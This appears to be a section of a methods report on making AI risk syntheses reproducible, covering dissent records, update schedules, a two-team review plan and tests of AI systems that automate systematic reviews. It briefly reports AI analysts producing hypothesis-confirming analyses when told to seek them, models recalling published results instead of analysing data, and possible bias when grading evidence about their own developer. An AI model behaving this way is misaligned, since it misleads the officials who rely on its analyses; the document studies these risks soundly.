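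The IPCC's likelihood terms would be especially unhelpful for ranking AI risks. The highest chance of catastrophe in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues was 21.5%, so all 24 risks would count as "unlikely" and the ranking would be lost. Two teams that estimated a risk at 2% and 30% could both call it "unlikely" and seem to agree. AI assessments should therefore give the numbers and use the words only as a supplement.

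### Recording dissent

A single number or confidence level can hide a split among the authors. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise teams to decide early which findings need a collective view and which need a description of the range of views, and to agree on a process before any dispute starts. A useful record of dissent includes how many authors hold each view on a finding, their reasons, and what evidence would change their minds. Neither of the international AI reports published in 2026 contains such a record.

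The IPCC keeps a detailed record of disagreement with outside reviewers. Authors must answer every external comment on their formal drafts, and the panel publishes the comments and answers once governments have accepted the report. The workshop material calls this work particularly onerous.

Nobody appears to have tested whether recording dissent makes a synthesis more reproducible, but there is some evidence about how readers respond to conflicting conclusions. In *Mitigating Disputes Originated by Multiple Discordant Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* (2022), Puljak, Parmelli and colleagues showed doctors and methodologists summaries of four conflicting reviews of drugs that dissolve blood clots in the lungs. Of the 34 who gave a recommendation, 5 were strongly in favour of the treatment, 22 weakly in favour and 7 weakly against. The conflict seems to have made most of them cautious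 without preventing a decision. When asked what else they would want to see, 62% named the list of studies in each review.

Recorded dissent also has a political drawback, because a company that opposes regulation can quote the one author who disagreed. Publishing the number of authors on each side makes this harder but does not prevent it.

### Scheduling updates

Authors who can choose when to update may be quicker to reopen a verdict they dislike. The team can remove this choice by setting dates for new searches in advance and naming the kinds of result that would trigger an earlier update. For the review by Uuk and colleagues, a suitable trigger would be any new study that finds situational awareness, because one such study could change the label.

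Frequent updates increase the risk of false positives. If a team tests accumulating data four times at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 13%. The team can reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence at each update.

Schedules also fail when the people who control them have reasons to delay. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* describes how governments could not agree on a timeline for the IPCC's next set of reports. One former author suspects certain countries want to reduce the reports' influence on climate policy. The organisers of an AI assessment should therefore agree on dates, and secure money for updates, before anyone knows what the first verdict will be.

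### A six-month plan for two teams

Suppose that the organisers of an international AI assessment want a chapter on cyberattacks. They recruit two teams of four people from institutions that rarely work together, and ask both teams the same questions:

1. How likely is it that a publicly available AI system can break into a well-defended company network without human help?
2. By how much has AI increased the number of successful attacks in the past year?
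3. How likely is it that an AI-assisted attack will cause at least $100 billion in damage within five years?

| Month | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Both teams comment on the questions. The organisers then fix the wording, the definitions and a common cut-off date. Each team registers its own protocol. |
| 2–3 | The teams search, screen and grade separately, with two people for each decision. |
| 4 | Each team submits its first answers with ranges and reasons. Only then do the teams exchange evidence lists, but not answers. |
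| 5 | Each team reads the documents it lacked, varies its main choices in a small multiverse analysis and submits its second answers. |
| 6 | The teams see each other's answers, write traceable accounts and record their remaining disagreements. The organisers publish both rounds. |

When the lists arrive, each team goes through the documents that only the other team used and marks each one "missed" or "rejected". Suppose team A used 60 documents and team B used 50, with 25 in common. Together they used 85 different documents, and the corrected covered area is 25/85, or 29%. If the teams missed 39 of the other 60 documents and rejected 21, most of the difference came from searching. The 21 rejected documents show where the teams' inclusion criteria differ, which a better search would not change.

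The answers might look like this:

| Question | First answers (A, B) | Second answers (A, B) | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can break in | 80%, 35% | 80%, 75% | 45 to 5 points |
| 2. Increase in attacks | 10%, 40% | 12%, 38% | 30 to 26 points |
| 3. $100 billion in damage | 4%, 5% | 2%, 12% | 1 to 10 points |

On the first question, team B had missed several test reports and changed its answer after reading them, so missing evidence explains most of the original gap.

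The gap on the second hardly changes when both teams have the same documents. Team A counts only attacks in which investigators confirmed the use of AI, while team B also accepts estimates from security companies. Another search would not settle this disagreement in judgement. A government could instead pay for better incident reports, or decide which definition suits its purpose.

The third question is the most instructive because the teams agreed at first only by coincidence. Team A had seen the alarming test reports but doubted that such tests predict real damage. Team B trusted such tests but hadn't seen the reports, and it raised its estimate after reading them. Team A lowered its estimate after reading team B's documents on how quickly companies had recovered from past attacks. If the organisers had published only the first answers, an official would have seen two independent teams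 in close agreement.

The separation between evidence and judgement isn't perfect. Teams may stick too closely to their first answers, as Mastrandrea and colleagues warn, and then the second gap exaggerates the disagreement in judgement. A team may also guess the other's views from its list and move towards them. To check for both problems, the organisers can ask a few outsiders who have seen neither set of answers to work from the combined list. If the outsiders' answers are spread between those of the two teams, the evidence is probably compatible with both teams' answers. If they cluster around one team's answer, the other team may have been too slow to change its mind.

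If all eight people work half-time for six months, the plan takes 24 person-months, compared with 12 for one team. Six months is tight, and is realistic only because the teams have three narrow questions. The York and Oregon centres needed about eight months to get from the patient data to draft reports, although they had many more outcomes to analyse.

### Speed, false agreement and bad questions

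Many people who work on AI would object that the field moves too fast for these procedures, and they have a point. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of software task that AI can complete more than triples in six months, so an answer to the first question could be out of date when the chapter appears. The organisers can reduce this problem by adding a short search before the second answers, with a later cut-off date for both teams. For questions about current capabilities, frequent small updates may be more useful than a second team.

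But the need for speed is a poor reason to skip writing down individual views, fixing a cut-off date or publishing the list of evidence, because these steps take days, not months. Teams can also take shortcuts where they do the least harm. *Paper 2*, a guide to rapid reviews, cites a study in which experienced people who screened alone missed 3% of eligible studies, while less experienced people missed 6%. A team in a hurry could therefore give the screening to its most experienced member. Clear rules also save time later, because a new team, or perhaps an AI system, can add recent studies without starting again.

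Rules can also make people appear to agree when they don't. If both teams had to use the same inclusion criteria and grading scale, they would probably give more similar answers, but partly because the organisers had made their choices for them. Detailed manuals carry a serious risk of this. In the six-month plan, the teams share only the questions, the definitions and the cut-off date, and each writes its own protocol. They also submit their second answers before starting on a joint text, so nobody can quietly remove a disagreement to make the chapter read better.

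Finally, a protocol can commit teams to a bad question. The first question in the plan covers only publicly available systems. If the teams discover in the second month that stolen or unreleased models are the main danger, they can register a dated amendment and answer both versions of the question. They shouldn't replace the original question without disclosing the change, because readers couldn't tell whether they had changed it to suit the evidence.

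A second team offers little protection against a poorly framed question, since both teams receive the same question and may agree on a useless answer. It helps to involve the people who will use the answer while the question can still be reworded, as some climate researchers cited in the workshop material recommend. The rhBMP-2 project also revised its research aims after both centres had commented on them. Organisers who need to shorten the six-month plan should therefore shorten the work that comes after the first month.

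## Using AI systems to repeat and test a synthesis

A second team roughly doubles the cost of a synthesis, so organisers seldom pay for one and almost never for a third. AI systems make extra runs cheap. *LUMEN* (Huang and Lin, 2026) describes a set of language models that carries out a medical review from the search to a draft manuscript. Its five test reviews cost between $19.51 and $29.04 each in model fees, with a median of $22.65. None took longer than 11 hours, whereas human teams need a median of 67 weeks. The fees leave out the time people spend framing the question and checking the output, so the real saving is smaller than the fees suggest.

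At that price, a hundred runs of one review would cost about $2,300. An organiser could run a multiverse analysis of the whole review, from the search to the grading, and count how often the verdict changes. Until now, most people have had to guess how often it would. The count is informative only if the systems do each step of the review well enough.

### Accuracy at each step

The table compares AI systems with people on three steps. The search figures are for TrialMind, which *PARIS* (2026) summarises. The other figures are for otto-SR, the subject of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*.

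| Step | AI system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Search: relevant studies found | 71% to 83% | 14% to 23% |
| Screening: relevant studies kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: irrelevant studies rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction: values correct | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The human figures for searching are too low to represent a professional search. The test used studies from 100 published reviews, and human reviewers had originally found all of those studies. The people compared with otto-SR were graduate-level researchers, so experienced reviewers might have done better.

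The advantage of using AI for data extraction also varies. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which people with AI help extracted 91% of values correctly, compared with 89% for people without it. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a guideline for AI-assisted reviews, cites a test in which some models extracted means and standard deviations from clinical trials with only 24% to 56% accuracy. Calculation is the least troublesome step because developers can leave it to ordinary statistical code.

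AI systems did much worse on a harder test. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su et al., 2026) had 12 combinations of models and search tools redo 86 published meta-analyses. The best search tool placed 91.7% of the original studies among its first 200 results, but no system listed more than 51.2% of them in its finished report. Even when given only the correct studies, GPT-5.4 listed just 48% of them. The systems' conclusions (positive, negative or mixed) matched those of the original reviewers in only 51% to 62% of cases.

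Most of these systems wrote the whole report in one step from titles and abstracts, which probably explains part of the gap with otto-SR. But a version that screened articles separately did no better, and accepted only 49% of the relevant studies it had retrieved. Readers can therefore infer little about one system's accuracy from another's, even when both use recent models.

### Re-running published reviews

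Otto-SR's developers used it to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which Huang and Lin say took two days. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. After two people checked the discrepancies, the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. Some of these changes may be due to newer trials, which the original reviewers could not have included.

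Another re-run directly concerns an AI risk. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) asked their system whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than other messages, mostly written by humans. A human team had published a meta-analysis on this question in 2025. The system received only the question, and its run took half an hour and cost about $1.50. The effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that AI was more persuasive.

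| | Human team | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effect sizes from those studies | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled effect (95% interval) | 0.020 (−0.048 to 0.093) | 0.143 (0.059 to 0.226) |

The two reviews include ten distinct studies between them and share five, which gives a corrected covered area of 50%. AutoSynthesis missed one study in its search and could not obtain the full text of another. Of the three studies that only AutoSynthesis included, one appeared after the human team's search and one was on a website the team had not searched. AutoSynthesis should have excluded the third because it measured which messages people preferred rather than whether the messages persuaded them.

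Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20. That tolerance is too wide here because it is larger than either effect. An official would conclude from the automated review that AI is more persuasive, but from the human review that this has not been shown. The cut-off date may also matter, since AutoSynthesis estimated an effect of 0.39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.07 for the much older GPT-3, although the differences between models were not statistically significant.

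### Thousands of analyses of the same data

AI systems can also replace human analysts in studies of how analysts reach different conclusions from the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran four models nearly 5,000 times on three datasets. In each run, the model received a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and chose its own method. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as invalid. The remaining runs still produced different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis and, on one dataset, about the direction of the effect.

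The instructions had a large influence. In some runs, the AI system was told that the hypothesis was implausible, while in others it was told to search hard for an analysis that confirmed it. Support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher in the second group, depending on the dataset. Most of the shift came from the instruction to look for confirmation, since describing the hypothesis as plausible had a modest effect.

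Anyone who wants a particular answer can therefore generate hundreds of defensible analyses and publish the most convenient one. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) proposes checking for this with the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the published one. If 6 of 200 AI analyses reach or exceed the published effect, the m-value is 0.03, and readers have reason to ask why the researchers chose such an unusual method. When 42 human teams analysed the same data on immigration, 13.5% of their analyses had an m-value below 0.05. If the teams had chosen at random among plausible methods, about 5% would have.

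The m-value depends on which methods the AI systems consider plausible, so their blind spots can affect it. It also can't reveal a fault in the data. If a test of AI deception measures the wrong thing, reanalyzing its results won't fix the problem. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that easy analysis can fill the literature with plausible positive results unless researchers also run new experiments designed to prove them wrong.

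### Robustness checks on cancer research

*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed check of this kind so far. It began with 20 papers based on a large US cancer registry. An AI agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 specific claims. Missing or revised data accounted for 60% of the failures and the agent's own errors for 11%.

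The agent reproduced every claim for 579 findings. Liu and colleagues then looked for defensible changes in method that might alter these findings. In a structured procedure, a model listed the choices in a paper, proposed alternatives and tested them one at a time. In a freer procedure, a coding agent chose what to test. Each combination of model and procedure counts as one analyst.

| Analyst | Findings flagged |
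|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, structured | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, structured | 13 |
| Kimi K3, structured | 17 |
| GLM 5.3, structured | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, free | 12 |
| At least one analyst | 55 |
| At least two analysts | 14 |

The analysts flagged 55 findings (9.5%) as having a potentially consequential alternative, and 41 of these came from one analyst. The procedure affected the number of flagged findings as much as the model did, since GPT-5.6 Sol flagged five times as many when it worked freely.

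One of the co-authors, a medical expert who knows the registry, then examined ten flagged cases in depth. Nine did not establish a consequential change. In two of these, the alternative was probably worse than the original method. In one, an analyst's new definition of bone cancer added 3,974 records and made survival appear to improve, but it also changed which disease the paper was about. The other seven called only for a limited qualification. The tenth case remains open. The original researchers had attributed a rise in a rare melanoma mainly to tumours in the nasal cavity, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between the trends in nasal and other tumours.

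Liu and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that different analysts find different problems. An organiser who had relied on the most productive analyst would have missed 29 of the 55 findings. But we would also expect low overlap if many of the flags were false alarms, and the expert's review suggests that many were. Still, the flags were not purely random. Two or more analysts flagged 14 of the findings, compared with the roughly four we would expect if each analyst had flagged as many findings as it did, but at random.

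Several models are therefore useful for listing possible problems, but a person who knows the subject has to decide which are real. Ten cases and one reviewer are too few to estimate how many of the 55 would be confirmed on review. The check also wasn't fully independent, even though it used six analysts, because GPT-5.6 Sol produced the reproductions they all started from and scored how serious each alternative was.

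A separate test, in which two models wrote reports on the papers' research questions without seeing the papers, was more reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 39 of the 40 reports comparable with the originals and found no contradiction in their central conclusions.

### Errors that extra runs do not remove

Repeated runs of one model mostly repeat its mistakes. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.9, a hundred runs are equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges. Different models also make some of the same errors. In two screening tests by Huang and Lin, every model missed the same relevant study. All 12 systems that Xie and colleagues tested left out the same 24% of the original studies.

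Models may also have seen the published result in training. If they recall it, their agreement looks like a successful repetition but adds no evidence. *GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), a guideline for reviews in software engineering, cites an examination of 29 papers that tested AI on study selection. Among those that used published reviews as the benchmark, only one used reviews that could not have been in the model's training data. Bertran and colleagues noticed in pilot runs that some models recalled a famous published result instead of analysing the data.

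Kitchenham and colleagues point out that providers can change filters and hidden instructions daily or even hourly without notice, so the same prompt may give a different answer next month under the same version name. A model's performance on one topic is also a poor guide to its performance on another. In tests by Huang and Lin, a small GPT model missed 1 of 10 relevant studies on one topic and 6 of 38 on another.

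Some human choices are hard to copy because nobody wrote them down as rules. In a review of insomnia treatment, the human team converted sleep scores into "improved by more than half" or "did not" to make the studies easier to compare. LUMEN did not make this clinical judgement, and its studies varied more as a result. But written criteria don't always help much. When Xie and colleagues withheld them from GPT-5.4, the share of original studies in its reports changed by only one percentage point.

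AI risk also raises a conflict of interest, because a model from OpenAI or Anthropic might have to grade evidence about its own developer. Its training could make it too lenient or, if the developer overcorrected, too harsh. None of these studies tested for this bias. An organiser could swap the company names in a document and see whether the grade changes, though a model may still recognise a well-known test. Using models from several developers would also help, but those developers are rivals and may have similar interests in how regulators see the industry.

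### What the 2026 guidelines ask authors to record

Developers of AI review tools usually report good performance but seldom safeguards that others can verify, according to Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*. ARISMA and GUEST are attempts to change that. Both ask authors to record:

- the tool, its version, the date of use, the settings and the full prompts
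- how the tool performed on a sample that people had already judged
- what people checked, and how much work this took or how often they overruled the tool
- financial ties, such as a relationship with the company that sells the model

Moghaddam and Alipour add a log of important failures and a count of records in each language before and after AI filtering, because a model may discard relevant work that is not in English. They also want authors to repeat the trial on known studies whenever the model, the prompt or the criteria change. Kitchenham and colleagues ask for the full counts of correct and incorrect decisions. Nearly all records in a search are irrelevant, so a model can be over 96% accurate without finding any relevant studies.

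The guidelines differ on how much AI may do. Moghaddam and Alipour let it fill in forms and draft summaries that people then verify. Kitchenham and colleagues would use it for qualitative synthesis and evidence grading only to check work that people have already done. This restriction seems too strict for medicine, because Otto-SR agreed almost perfectly with human judgements on the risk of bias in randomised trials (0.98). The restriction is more reasonable for AI risk, which, like software engineering, has many types of study and no agreed tool for grading them.

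A log lets outsiders see what happened, but they can't repeat the run if the provider has withdrawn the model. Using an openly available model and keeping a copy would solve this. A randomized trial may provide better evidence on the tools. One design presented at the National Academies would randomly assign AI tools to tasks in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews and compare them with conventional methods.

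### What an AI risk assessment could automate now

Nearly all these tests cover reviews with numerical results, mostly in medicine, so AI systems may not be as accurate on documents about AI risk. They are therefore safest to use as an additional check, with people making the final decision.

Screening is the easiest place to start. The AI Risk Repository team left 9,343 of its records unscreened. Screening cost Huang and Lin about half a cent per record in the most expensive of their five reviews. At that rate, a model could read all the unscreened records for roughly $50 and pass the promising ones to a person. Models from several developers could also sort the repository's 1,725 risks into its categories, so that human coders could concentrate on the entries where the models disagree. For Uuk and colleagues' review of loss of control, ordinary code could run a full multiverse analysis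 of the published scores, and a monthly AI search could look for new studies that might change a label.

People still have to write the question, decide whether forecasts count as evidence alongside recorded harms, and negotiate access to confidential test results. Running a model a hundred times on the Delphi questionnaire would show how much that model's answers vary, but it would not replace asking experts with different experience.

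The final wording needs particular care in assessment reports, which are mostly prose. Moghaddam and Alipour cite research in which AI summaries of scientific work were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain overly broad generalisations. A model that turns "some systems deceived testers in a laboratory" into "AI systems deceive people" has changed the conclusion even though the evidence is the same. A person should therefore check every sentence that could affect a decision against its source.
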